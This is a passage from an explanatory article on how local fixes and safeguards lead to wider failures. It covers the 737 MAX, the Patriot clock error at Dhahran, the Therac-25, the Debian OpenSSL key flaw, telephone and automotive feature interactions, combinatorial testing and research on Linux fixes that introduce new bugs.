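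The FAA approved the MAX 10 on 20 October 2026, after nearly 1,000 test flights. Khaleej Times' *US regulator certifies Boeing's 737 MAX 10, clearing way for deliveries* (2026) reports that the smaller MAX 7 was approved in August, after a review of more than eight years. Boeing originally planned to deliver the first MAX 10 in 2020, and KJZZ's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026) reports that it now plans to do so in 2027.

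Before approving the MAX 10, the FAA required an enhanced angle-of-attack system. According to Centre for Aviation's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10, deliveries to commence* (2026), this requirement addressed the act and recommendations from the US accident investigators. Boeing will add the system to existing aircraft over the coming years. Until it finishes, airlines may operate MAX aircraft with and without the system, so training and maintenance staff will need to track the differences.

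The FAA has also returned some authority to Boeing. In 2019, the FAA took over certifying that each new MAX was fit to fly, a separate step from approving the design. The Independent's *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight* reports that in 2025 the FAA began sharing this task with Boeing, with their inspectors working alternate weeks. The FAA said this would free its inspectors for closer checks on the production line. In the same month, it sought $3.1 million in fines from Boeing over alleged safety violations in 2023 and 2024, including some related to a January 2024 accident in which a panel blew out of a MAX 9 in flight.

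## Other accidents in which a fix or a safeguard played a part

On the Mars Polar Lander and the 737 MAX, engineers misjudged how a change would interact with the rest of the vehicle. Fixes can also do harm in other ways. People applied a fix to a missile battery in only some of the places that needed it. A fix to a cryptographic library removed something other programs relied on. A fix to a radiotherapy machine convinced people that it was safe when it was still dangerous.

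### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot air-defence battery protecting the Dhahran air base did not engage the missile. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, traced the failure to the way the battery's computer converted time.

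After the radar detected a missile, the computer predicted where it would appear next and processed signals only from that region, called the range gate. The prediction depended on the missile's speed and the time of the last detection. The computer's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, so the program multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has infinitely many digits, but the computer's registers held only 24. Skeel calculated in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* that the stored value was 0.1 × (1 − 2<sup>−20</sup>), about one part in a million too small.

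The battery had been running for over 100 hours. In 100 hours the clock counts 3,600,000 tenths of a second, and each tenth loses 0.1 × 2<sup>−20</sup> seconds in the conversion, for a total error of about 0.343 seconds. GAO put the speed of a Scud at 3,750 miles per hour, or 1,676 metres per second, which gives an error of about 575 metres. GAO's table gives 687 metres, which implies a speed of about 2,000 metres per second. According to the same table, the battery would already have lost track of a Scud after 20 hours, when the error reached 137 metres.

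Skeel noticed that this could not be the whole explanation. The prediction depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if the program converts both times in the same way, the errors almost cancel. He found that programmers had recently added a more accurate conversion to help the Patriot cope with fast ballistic missiles. About half a dozen places in the program needed it, but the programmers did not insert it in all of them. Suppose two pulses are one second apart after 100 hours:

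| Conversion | First pulse (s) | Second pulse (s) | Calculated interval (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old for both | 359,999.6567 | 360,000.6567 | 1.0000 |
| Accurate for both | 360,000.0000 | 360,001.0000 | 1.0000 |
| Old for the first, accurate for the second | 359,999.6567 | 360,001.0000 | 1.3433 |

If the software had used the old conversion for both times, the interval would have been wrong by about a millionth of a second, in which a Scud travels less than two millimetres. The partial correction made one of the two times more accurate but the difference between them much less accurate.

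GAO does not mention the partial correction, and Skeel cites only "further inquiries" as his source for it. But his explanation accounts for the 20 per cent shift in the range gate that Israeli recordings showed after eight hours, and GAO's does not. A consistent conversion error would have been far too small to cause that shift.

The Army received those recordings two weeks before the attack. US commanders also had portable data recorders but chose not to use them, fearing the devices might shut the system down unexpectedly. Army officials thought the Israeli experience was unusual, since the Patriot's designers had expected crews to move it often and run it for only a few hours in one place. They still corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. Five days later they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. GAO estimated the limit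 by proportion. Eight hours of running shifted the gate by 20 per cent, so 20 hours would shift it by 50 per cent, at which point the system could not track a Scud. Crews could have avoided the problem by restarting the computer every few hours, which took 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

### The Therac-25 radiation machine

The Therac-25, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), treated tumours with either electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment used a beam current about 100 times greater, because a filter absorbed most of the radiation. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each kind of treatment. If the machine fired the strong beam with the turntable in the wrong position, nothing weakened or spread it before it reached the patient.

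The Therac-20 radiation therapy machine had mechanical interlocks and protective circuits that worked independently of its computer. AECL left many of these out of its successor, the Therac-25, and relied on software checks instead. AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors, yet it put the probability of the computer choosing the wrong energy at 10<sup>−11</sup> without justifying the figure. Eleven of the machines were in use, and six patients received massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987.

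No official body investigated the accidents as a whole. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed them from lawsuits, letters and the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA):

| Date | Place | AECL's initial response |
|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | Told the hospital's physicist that the suspected malfunction was impossible |
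| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | Blamed a switch and redesigned the switch logic |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Said the machine could not have caused the injury |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Found nothing wrong and suggested an electrical fault |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Told hospitals to disable a key, then planned wider changes |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | Told users to check the turntable by eye, then found a second software fault |

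After the Hamilton accident, AECL's engineers could not reproduce the malfunction. They suspected that a switch reporting the turntable's position had failed briefly, and changed the design so that a single faulty switch could no longer give the computer a wrong position. AECL then told hospitals that its analysis showed an improvement in safety of "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. Leveson, in *Medical Devices*, suggests that AECL may have combined the probability of a switch failure, typically one in 100,000, with the probabilities for the other protections. That calculation would not account for software errors. Leveson and Turner think a software error was the more likely cause at Hamilton, because the accident closely resembled a later one with a known software error.

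AECL's claim made the next injury harder to recognise. When a patient at Yakima developed striped burns in December 1985, the hospital's staff considered chemotherapy as a cause and X-rayed her heating pad to compare its wires with the stripes. The hospital's medical physicist later wrote that, given such an improvement in safety, they had not believed the machine could have malfunctioned.

The physicist at Tyler, Fritz Hager, worked with the machine's operator to find the fault behind the two accidents there. The operator had typed "x" for X-rays out of habit, then changed it to "e" for electrons. The software took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets and could miss a correction made during that time. One part of the program then kept the beam settings for X-rays while another moved the turntable to the position for electrons. Operators had earlier complained that entering a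 treatment took too long, so AECL had let them copy existing values by pressing the return key. This shortcut helped an experienced operator finish a correction within the eight seconds.

The beam was too strong for the instrument that measured the dose, so it gave a low reading. In the first Tyler accident, the screen showed 6 units when the operator had asked for 202. She pressed the key to continue, as she usually did when the machine paused, and the patient received a second overdose. Both Tyler patients died from their injuries.

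AECL first wrote to hospitals, asking them to remove the cap from the up-arrow key and tape over its contacts so that nobody could use it to edit. The FDA objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the danger. AECL then planned corrections to the software and hardware. In September 1986 it told the FDA that the plan improved safety "by many orders of magnitude", but it had not yet installed the changes when the second Yakima accident happened in January 1987. In that accident, the beam came on while the turntable was in a position meant only for aligning the patient with a light. The patient should have received 86 rads in total and may have received 8,000 to 10,000. The software fault differed from the one at Tyler, although AECL's quality assurance manager said that the planned changes would have prevented this accident too.

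An independent consultant hired after the Hamilton accident recommended in September 1985 that a device other than the computer check the turntable's position. Canada's radiation regulator asked for the same in November. AECL did not install such a device, and four more patients received overdoses. In February 1987 the FDA recommended that hospitals stop routine treatment with the machine and required a hardware interlock on the turntable.

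The position check would have dealt most directly with the second Yakima accident. At Tyler the turntable was where the operator's final choice required, but the beam was wrong, so a turntable check alone might have missed the problem. AECL's plan therefore also included a circuit that cut off the beam after a single pulse above a safe level. The earlier protection needed three high readings in a row and took 0.3 seconds, long enough to deliver a massive overdose. In 1987 a new safety analysis found four more potentially hazardous parts of the machine, including the beam shutoff, that the fourth version of the plan did not cover. Edward Miller of the FDA wrote that year that nobody could be certain of having found every software fault, but that the added protections would prevent a catastrophe if another appeared.

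AECL's original decision to give safety functions to software is an example of the "new part" route, one of the four routes from a local fix to a system-level failure. The return-key shortcut is an example of another, the "missing interaction". The switch redesign fits none of the four well, since it probably made the switch more dependable and added no danger of its own. It did harm because people at AECL and in the hospitals believed it had removed the cause of the overdoses. Leveson and Turner conclude that correcting each software flaw as it appeared did not make the machine safe, because the next flaw could still harm a patient.

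A hardware backup provides this protection only if it is independent of the software. Leveson notes in *The Therac-25*, an article written thirty years after the accidents, that software often controls the hardware backups engineers still use.

### Debian's cryptographic keys

In April 2006, Richard Kettlewell asked the developers of Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, to deal with warnings about OpenSSL, a library that many programs use for encryption. The warnings came from Valgrind, a program that looks for errors in how other programs use memory. They concerned OpenSSL's random number generator, where the same instruction appeared in two places. Each copy mixed the contents of a block of memory into the generator's internal state.

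One of the two copies handled data that a program supplied to make the generator unpredictable. The other ran when a program asked for random numbers, and mixed in whatever was already in the memory where those numbers would go. This might add a little randomness and could do no harm. Either copy could trigger the warning if the program had not yet written anything to the memory that copy used.

Kurt Roeckx, a Debian developer, asked OpenSSL's developers about removing both copies. In his message, quoted in the mailing-list thread *The perils of security tools*, he wrote, "I have no idea what effect this really has on the RNG" (the random number generator). Debian removed both copies, and its record of the request, *valgrind-clean the RNG* (2006), shows that the request was closed on 14 May. One person in the thread complains that nobody on the OpenSSL side checked exactly which code Roeckx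 meant. Another, writing from the OpenSSL side, blames Debian for acting before it understood the warning, and adds that OpenSSL already had an option to leave out the harmless copy.

The warnings stopped, but the generator now ignored almost all the data meant to make it unpredictable. According to *The actual change*, a message in Debian's bug log, the program that detects the resulting weak keys needed a table of only about 250,000 entries. At 1,000 keys a second, an attacker could test 250,000 keys in just over four minutes. A sound 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> possible values.

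Weimer (2008), in *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator*, announced on 13 May 2008 that Luciano Bello had discovered that the random number generator in Debian's openssl package was predictable. Weimer wrote that Debian uploaded the first vulnerable version on 17 September 2006. Installing the corrected package was not enough, because keys generated by an affected version stayed weak. Users had to replace all of these keys, including any they had copied to computers that did not run Debian.

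Some keys from before the change were also at risk. A signature made with the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA) uses a fresh secret number, k. The signature consists of two public numbers, r and s, where

s = k<sup>−1</sup>(h + x·r) mod q.

Here h is calculated from the message, x is the private key, and q is a public prime number. Someone who guesses k can solve this for the private key:

x = r<sup>−1</sup>(s·k − h) mod q.

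A strong DSA key therefore became unsafe if its owner had used it to sign anything on an affected Debian system. Weimer advised users to treat all such keys as compromised.

This was a broken assumption. Programs that created keys relied on OpenSSL for unpredictable numbers. They requested them in the same way as before and received numbers of the right length and format, so nothing in the interface showed that the numbers had become predictable. Testing one key would not have revealed the fault either. Like the security properties described earlier, unpredictability cannot be checked from a single run, because it depends on which other keys the generator could have produced. A test that generated many keys could have found the fault by producing duplicates. If a system can produce 250,000 equally likely keys, a collection of about 590 has an even chance of containing a duplicate.

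### What accident reports leave out

Debian's developers later found a way to do what Kettlewell had wanted. A Debian patch for a 2010 version of OpenSSL removes a source of warnings by disabling only the copy of the instruction that runs when a program asks for random numbers, leaving the essential copy in place. This local fix changed the same component for the same purpose as the earlier one, but it succeeded. It harmed nobody, so it never led to a security announcement.

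Safeguards that work can be just as hard to notice. The Therac-20 contained the same software fault that caused the Tyler deaths. At the University of Chicago, the machine's fuses and circuit breakers tripped as often as three times a week whenever a new class of students started using it, then gave no trouble for months. After hearing about the Therac-25, the physicist there, Frank Borger, checked his own machine and found that the students' unusual ways of editing the treatment settings triggered the fault, and that the protective circuits kept the beam from turning on. Until then the failures had seemed only a nuisance. The two machines differed in other ways, but this comparison is better evidence for independent hardware safeguards than the Therac-25 accidents alone, because it includes a machine on which the fault occurred and nobody was hurt.

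Many failures also go unreported. Leveson and Turner cite a US government study, presented to Congress in 1989, which found that the FDA learned of less than 1 per cent of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. The FDA apparently did not learn of the Marietta overdose until after the Tyler accidents, although the patient had sued AECL in 1985.

Hindsight can also make it seem obvious that the Army should have calculated GAO's 20-hour limit for the Patriot, which takes one line of arithmetic. The Army had the necessary figure, but its officials believed that crews rarely ran the system for eight hours at a time, so they had little reason to work out what would happen after 20. A correct calculation might not have saved the soldiers at Dhahran. Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

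Later investigators may be too confident about causes, just as the original ones were. AECL blamed the switch for the Hamilton accident, though it could not make the switch fail. The software explanation is more plausible, but it is based on a resemblance to another accident. Leveson and Turner acknowledge that nobody can determine which software errors, if any, caused the first three overdoses.

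The Army modified the Patriot's software six times during the war, and Skeel links one change to the deaths. These six changes can't show how often fixes are dangerous, since people examined them only because 28 soldiers had died. Estimating that rate requires a complete record of changes, which software projects often keep. The hospitals that used the Therac-25 did not even have a printed log of what the machine had done.

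## Feature interactions in telephone and car software

Most of the interactions described so far were discovered through accidents, but telephone engineers met interactions so often in everyday service that they could study them as a class. In the 1960s, telephone companies began to control their switches by computer, which let them sell features, or additions to the basic service such as call waiting and call forwarding. *Feature interaction* (Calder, Kolberg and colleagues, 2002), a survey of the research that followed, explains that different developers usually added these features at different times and tested each one in isolation.

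A feature interaction occurs when one feature changes the behaviour of another. Braithwaite and Atlee's *Towards Automated Detection of Feature Interactions* describes the problem as a new feature disrupting a system's existing features and services. They wrote in the early 1990s, when telephone companies had thousands of features, too many for people to check every combination.

Even 100 features make 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs. If customers can switch each feature on or off, there are 2<sup>100</sup> combinations, or about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup>. A computer testing a million combinations per second would need about 40 million billion years to test them all.

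### Two features on one busy line

The survey's simplest example involves one customer with two features. Suppose Ann has call waiting, which beeps when a second caller rings during a call and lets her switch between the two. She also has forwarding when busy, which sends the second caller to a colleague.

1. Ann is talking to Ben.
2. Cal dials Ann's number.
3. The switch finds that her line is busy.
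4. Call waiting responds by beeping, and forwarding responds by sending Cal to the colleague.

The switch cannot both beep Ann and forward Cal's call to the colleague. Neither feature contains an error, and the outcome may depend on something nobody chose, such as which program runs first.

Braithwaite and Atlee's model makes the outcome predictable by stacking the features in order of priority on top of the basic call software. Before the basic software moves a call from one stage to the next, it notifies the features from the top of the stack down, and any of them can substitute a different step. With call waiting on top, a call to a busy line produces a beep, and forwarding cannot act on it. Somebody still has to choose the order, and Ann might prefer a different one on days when she is in meetings.

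### Forwarding past a screening list

Interactions are harder to find when the features belong to different customers. In another example from Calder and colleagues, one customer has screening, which blocks outgoing calls to listed numbers, and another has forwarding when busy. Suppose a company has used screening to block calls from its office phones to number C.

1. Somebody in the office dials Ben at number B.
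2. The screening feature compares B with the list, finds no match and lets the call through.
3. Ben's line is busy.
4. Ben's forwarding feature sends the call to C.
5. C's phone rings, and the office is connected to the number that the company blocked.

Each feature worked as its developers intended when they tested it alone. The features act at different stages of the call and may run in different parts of the network, so testing either customer's line alone would miss the problem. An engineer could make the switch check the list again after forwarding and refuse the call. This fix would stop Ben's forwarding from working for some callers, and a caller who heard the refusal might guess where Ben's calls go.

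Zave (1999), a telephone software researcher at AT&T, describes a similar failure at the receiving end in her *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction*. Carol blocks calls from Alice, but Bob forwards his calls to Carol. When Alice calls Bob, the forwarding feature replaces her number with Bob's, because Bob is responsible for that part of the call. Carol's phone rings because the call appears to come from Bob. If she misses it and presses a button to return the call, the switch calls Bob's number and forwards the call back to her. Like the "flaps extended" signal, the caller's number has two possible meanings. It can identify either the person calling or the person responsible for the connection.

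Zave's email example shows how an interaction between features can leak information. Bob writes to Alice through a service that hides his address, and his mail program sends automatic replies while he is on holiday. When the service forwards a message from Alice, the program replies directly to her from Bob's real address. Neither feature malfunctions, but together they reveal Bob's identity to Alice.

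### Three lines of remedy

Calder and colleagues sort the research into software engineering, formal methods, and techniques that work while calls are in progress.

Some software engineers tried to prevent interactions by design. Michael Jackson and Zave's Distributed Feature Composition architecture passes each call through a chain of features, so developers can see where one feature might affect another. Other researchers used quick rules to filter out pairs of features that were unlikely to interact, leaving specialists to study the rest. A filter that removed 95 per cent of the 4,950 pairs would leave about 250, but any harmful interaction among the other 4,700 would reach customers. Calder and colleagues found too few published experiments to judge how well either approach worked.

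Formal methods use a mathematical description of each feature. In one common form, an engineer shows that the basic service with screening has one property and that the basic service with forwarding has another, then checks whether the service with both features keeps both properties. For example, the screening property might be "no call from the office connects to C" and the forwarding property "a call to Ben's busy line connects to C". A program that explores possible calls will find that the combination breaks one of these properties when the office rings Ben. If the screening property had been "nobody in the office can dial C", the combination would have passed. The result depends on whether the property describes what the customer wanted or only how the feature works.

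Other formal methods look for general symptoms, such as an endless loop or two conflicting next steps. Calder and colleagues think these methods may be better at finding interactions nobody predicted. In one of Zave's examples, a company forwards Alice's office number to a service that passes calls to wherever she is. When she is in her office, the service sends the call back to the office number, and the call loops. A program can find this loop even if nobody predicted it. The same search would miss the screening failure, because that call ends in an ordinary conversation.

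Features are also hard for formal methods because a new feature usually makes some true statement about the old service false. "A caller who rings a busy line hears the busy tone" is true until somebody adds forwarding. In ordinary logic, adding a statement never removes a conclusion, so researchers had to develop special techniques. The number of possible states also grows so fast that only a few of the methods in the survey could examine all of them. Finally, a proof about a model is useful only if the model matches the network.

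Run-time techniques watch the network itself instead of modelling it. Dave Marples and Evan Magill built a feature manager that assumes an interaction whenever more than one feature tries to handle the same event. It tries the possible responses, undoes them, and then commits to one according to a fixed order of precedence. The manager would catch the conflict on Ann's line but miss the screening failure, because screening responds to the dialling and forwarding responds to the busy line. Its main advantage is that it needs no details of how the features work, which competing companies tend to keep secret.

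Some other managers need a table of how each pair of features should behave. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of features, from 4,950 for 100 features to 19,900 for 200, though Calder and colleagues call the growth of such tables exponential. Run-time techniques also slow the network down, and many resolve a conflict by ending the call. Calder and colleagues defend this choice because losing a call does little harm.

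Calder and colleagues report that several methods competed in two detection contests and found unexpected interactions. Most other experiments used interactions that the researchers already knew about, which shows that a method works in principle but not how many new problems it would find. Calder and colleagues thought it too pessimistic to say that the research had simply failed, since formal methods had greatly improved understanding of the problem. They could not tell how much the research had helped industry, because companies were reluctant to discuss their methods.

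### Interactions that people want

Zave objects to the assumption, common in this research, that every interaction is bad. Her main example is a set of features for handling a busy line, such as forwarding the call, interrupting the person or offering voicemail. Each has a priority and a condition that enables it, and the switch uses only the enabled feature with the highest priority. Voicemail may therefore stay off when its own description says it should start, an interaction the designers intended.

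The priority rule also makes the software easier to extend. Without it, a developer who added a tenth way of handling a busy line, meant to override the others, would have to edit the conditions of the other nine to exclude the cases the new one covers. With the rule, the developer only has to add the new feature. In this case, the interaction between features lets people work on them separately.

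Whether an interaction is good can also depend on facts that the software does not have. Suppose Alice forwards her calls to Bob, Bob forwards his to Carol, and somebody rings Alice. With these same settings, the call should go on to Carol if Alice is on holiday and Bob is her secretary, working today at Carol's desk. If Bob is on holiday and Alice is using his office, the call should stop at Bob's phone, because Carol is Bob's secretary.

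Zave concludes that engineers have to detect possible interactions, separate the good from the bad, prevent the bad ones and enable the good ones. A detection program can do only part of this work. Because some interactions are good, the number of interactions in a system is a poor measure of its danger.

### Dependencies between the features of a car

Carmakers used to keep a car's functions as independent as possible so that they could develop and produce them separately, but software ended much of that independence. In the software planned for a future BMW sports utility vehicle, 94 features control how the car drives or assist the driver. A network of 325 small processing steps produces these features, and one step can serve several of them. Vogelsang and Fuhrmann (2017), in *Why Feature Dependencies Challenge the Requirements Engineering of Automotive Systems*, measured how these features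 depend on each other. They counted a dependency whenever a step in one feature sends data to a step in another.

They found 1,451 dependencies, about a sixth of the 94 × 93 = 8,742 that were possible. Only nine features had none. The dependencies were very uneven:

| Number of other features | Median | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| That a feature receives data from | 3 | 48 |
| That a feature sends data to | 11 | 53 |

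Half of the features depended on three others or fewer, so an engineer could easily list their inputs. Changing a feature could affect more features than that, because half of them sent data to at least 11 others.

Engineers did not know about many of these connections. Four BMW experts, each responsible for between 12 and 46 features, looked at a sample of dependencies from their own areas and had not known about 58 per cent of them. The results table lists 100 dependencies in the sample, while the text mentions 89 that the experts discussed in depth, the same number they could explain after examining them. They had not known about 48 of those 89, or 54 per cent. If the same share applied elsewhere, an engineer changing a feature that sends data to 11 others would think of only about five of them. This is a rough estimate, because the sample is small and comes from one department.

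A simple program extracted all 1,451 dependencies from the company's database in about three seconds, but the list does not explain what each signal means to the feature that receives it. One of the experts said that engineers do not document dependencies between features that they know work together. This saves effort only until somebody changes one of the features.

The count is also a poor measure of how many dependencies are dangerous. The software had already passed several reviews and tests, so Vogelsang and Fuhrmann thought errors in its design were unlikely. A dependency can even make a car safer. Suppose cruise control is holding a car at 100 kilometres an hour when stability control brakes one wheel to stop a skid. The car slows down, so cruise control adds engine power, which may make the skid worse. The two features exchange no data and affect each other only through the car's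 speed. An engineer could prevent this by adding a signal that switches cruise control off during a skid, which would add one dependency to the count.

The count would not have included the original conflict. Vogelsang and Fuhrmann acknowledge that their method misses features connected through the car's surroundings. They also left out features that only share a processing step, because they could not tell without more information whether one affected the other. The BMW result is not unique, since an earlier study of a truck found that at least 69 per cent of its 55 features depended on or influenced others.

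A car offers fewer ways to resolve a conflict between features than a telephone network does, because a feature manager can drop a call but cannot simply drop a command to the brakes. Switching a feature off also removes whatever protection it gave, as when Uber disabled the factory-fitted emergency braking on its self-driving test cars.

Self-driving vehicles can also interact with each other. In *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles*, Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues (2026) cite recent studies in which tests of single vehicles missed critical behaviour that emerges when several vehicles meet. Their program, EVITA, searches for test scenarios that set off many different interactions while staying as simple as possible. In their experiments, it triggered a wider variety of interactions than the best existing methods. They expect this to make dangerous behaviour easier to find.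 That is plausible, but variety is only an indirect measure of how many dangers a test reveals.

### How many conditions trigger a failure

Nobody can test every combination of 100 features, but this matters less if failures rarely need more than a few conditions at once. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) investigates this by counting the conditions needed to trigger each failure in 329 error reports from a NASA system for scientific data. For example, if a microwave oven fails only when its power is on high and its timer is at 20 minutes, the count is two. The paper compares the result with earlier studies of medical devices, a web browser and a web server.

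Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), later added network security software and an aircraft collision-avoidance module. The table gives the percentage of failures that testers could trigger with no more than the stated number of conditions:

| Software | 1 condition | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
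| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| NASA data system | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Collision avoidance | Not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | 100 |

Testing each condition only by itself would have missed about a third of the failures in the medical devices and the NASA system, and 83 per cent of those in the network security software. Testing every pair would have missed between 3 and 47 per cent of failures, depending on the system. No failure in these studies needed more than six conditions to trigger it.

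The collision-avoidance figures come from tests on 41 versions of the module, into which researchers at Siemens had put realistic faults. Kuhn, Lei and Kacker (2008), in an earlier article also called *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, describe using a formal model of the module to work out the correct result for each test. Tests of every pair of conditions found 53 per cent of the faults, and tests of every combination of up to five found them all.

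Testers can cover small combinations of features with few tests, because each test covers many combinations at once. Ten tests are enough to cover every on/off combination for all 4,950 pairs of the 100 features. In the first test, every feature is off. Each feature is then on in five of the other nine tests. There are 126 ways to choose five tests out of nine, so every feature can have a different set. Any two sets of five out of nine overlap, so each pair of features is on together in at least one test. Because the sets are different but the same size, each pair also has a test in which only the first feature is on and another in which only the second is on.

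This plan has weaknesses. After the first test, more than half of the features are on in an average test, so a feature that blocks all incoming calls could hide a conflict between call waiting and forwarding. Somebody also has to know the correct result, which is difficult when customers disagree about it. The tests can also miss faults that depend on the order of events. For example, no combination of leg-sensor readings at 40 metres would have revealed the Mars Polar Lander's fault, because it depended on an earlier signal. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo warned that their approach might be less effective for software that depends on sequences of events. The approach also requires testers to divide continuous quantities, such as speed, into a few ranges and assume that the software treats all values within a range alike.

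The percentages may be too favourable. Only 109 of the 342 medical-device recalls contained enough information to count the conditions, and a failure with a complicated trigger may be harder to describe. None of the studies include failures that nobody has triggered. But Kuhn and colleagues noted that unclear browser and server reports had led to cautious counts, so some of the highest numbers may be too high. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a web page updated in June 2024, still describes all or nearly all failures as involving between one and six factors, but it does not guarantee that testing these combinations will find every defect.

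Engineers may still need to study several parts together to understand a hazard with a low count. The software failure that destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 had a count of one. A number conversion failed because the rocket flew faster horizontally than its predecessor, the Ariane 4. One test at the new speed could have revealed the fault, but only if somebody had realised that changing the rocket meant the software needed new tests. The false activation of MCAS on the 737 MAX also had a count of one, although its danger depended on much more than the sensor that triggered it.

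## How often bug fixes introduce new bugs

Researchers have used the change records of software projects, mostly operating systems, to estimate how often bug fixes go wrong. Their estimates range from about one fix in 700 to one in four, largely because the researchers counted different things.

### Wrong fixes in four operating systems

In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (2011), Yin, Yuan and colleagues sampled fixes for bugs found after release in Linux, OpenSolaris, FreeBSD and a commercial operating system that had been in development for 12 years. At least 14.8 to 24.4 per cent of these fixes were wrong and affected users. The share that introduced a new bug is probably smaller, because a wrong fix may only leave part of the old bug in place. According to *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011), a programmer's summary of the paper, almost half of the wrong fixes were serious enough to cause crashes,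 hangs, corrupted data or security problems.

Concurrency bugs, in which tasks running at the same time interfere with each other, were the hardest to fix, and developers got 39 per cent of those fixes wrong. The usual protection is a lock, which lets only one task at a time use some shared data. But if one task takes lock A and then lock B, while another takes B and then A, each can end up holding one lock and waiting forever for the other, which is called a deadlock. A developer who adds a lock to one function therefore has to know the order in which the rest of the system takes its locks.

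Developers who had never worked on the affected files wrote 27 per cent of the wrong fixes. This is evidence that unfamiliarity causes wrong fixes only if these newcomers wrote a smaller share of the correct ones. Suppose 200 of 1,000 fixes are wrong and newcomers wrote 54 of those. If newcomers wrote 270 of the 1,000 fixes, they were wrong 20 per cent of the time, the same as everyone else. If they wrote only 100, they were wrong 54 per cent of the time, against 16 per cent for the others. *Characterizing system failures in commercial and open source systems* (Yin, 2012) concludes only that inadequate knowledge of the code "may" raise the chance of a wrong fix.

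The programmer's summary gives two other reasons: developers and testers work on fixes in a hurry, and they concentrate on the reported bug. They often don't check for other places that need the same change, which leads to uneven fixes like the one to the Patriot software.

### Chains of regressions in Linux

A fix for one regression can cause another, forming a chain. Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, looked for such chains among 1,579 regressions reported in 57 versions of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Where they could, they identified the commits (recorded code changes) that had introduced or fixed each regression. They then drew an arrow from each commit to any bug it caused and from each bug to the commit that fixed it, and used a program to follow the arrows and find chains.

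One chain of regressions began with a commit meant to work around start-up software faults that affected a memory table used by Intel graphics chips. The commit caused crashes when software tried to use table entries that did not exist. Developers restricted access to the valid entries, but the new code failed to calculate the table's size on another family of chips. The fix for those chips caused a third regression, which developers fixed 290 days after the first report. The driver's main developer, Daniel Vetter, wrote that he would like to avoid "a regression fix for a regression fix for a regression fix".

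Of the 1,542 commits that fixed a regression, 60 (3.9 per cent) also introduced another. These 60 produced 100 chains containing 133 bugs. Many of the chains overlap, and one cluster of 14 bugs accounts for 24 chains. Xiao and colleagues measured a chain's length by its number of arrows. Fifty chains had three arrows and 45 had four, and chains of either length usually contain two bugs. The remaining five had six arrows.

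The later bug was usually close to the first in the code. In 83 chains, every bug was in the same subsystem, such as power management. But in 68 chains the last bug appeared in a later major version than the first, and in 13 of those it was at least four versions later. Most of the bugs were in drivers or other code close to the hardware, and a developer cannot test a fix on every model of laptop.

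In one version that Xiao and colleagues examined closely, bugs on chains took on average 2.4 times as long to fix as isolated regressions. However, chains account for few regressions overall. The 60 commits were only about 5 per cent of the 1,148 known to have introduced a regression. The rest had some other purpose, such as adding a feature or fixing a different kind of bug.

### Recent kernel fixes and security patches

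In *SoK*, Bai, She and colleagues (2026) studied 6,946 fixed Linux bugs reported by syzbot, a Google service that continuously tests the kernel with automatically generated inputs. At least 4.1 per cent of the fixes repaired another fix in the collection, and at least 2.1 per cent later needed repair themselves. The two figures can differ because one bad fix may need several repairs.

In one case, a fix made the kernel count an extra user of a network object, so that the object would stay in memory while the kernel briefly released a lock. Some connections had no such object, so the next fix made the kernel count a user only when the object existed. Bai and colleagues point out that no test recorded this rule, and that much of what makes kernel code correct is not written down anywhere. They also found that 4.2 per cent of fixes were in a different subsystem from the crash, so a developer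 who looks only where the crash happened will sometimes look in the wrong place.

*Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (2025) identifies 26 faulty security fixes in Linux. Eleven left some of the original defects unrepaired, and 15 repaired them wrongly or introduced new ones. Bai and colleagues attribute the faulty fixes to developers being misled by the symptom, overlooking similar modules, or making a new logic error. Twenty-six cases are too few to estimate how often fixes fail, especially as they include only fixes that somebody publicly identified as faulty. It's FOSS's *Linux Kernel Bugs Hide for 2+ Years on Average* describes a 2024 fix to Linux's network filtering code that a researcher bypassed a year later.

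Most vulnerabilities probably do not come from fixes. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026) compares the commits that introduced vulnerabilities with those that fixed them. The fixes were mostly small, while the commits that introduced vulnerabilities typically changed about three files and added about 94 lines, which is more like a new feature than a fix.

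### Tracing a bug to its cause

All these figures depend on finding the change that caused a bug. Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller (2005), in *When do changes induce fixes?*, introduced the best-known automatic method, now called SZZ after their initials. It works as follows:

1. Find a commit whose description mentions a known bug, and treat it as the fix.
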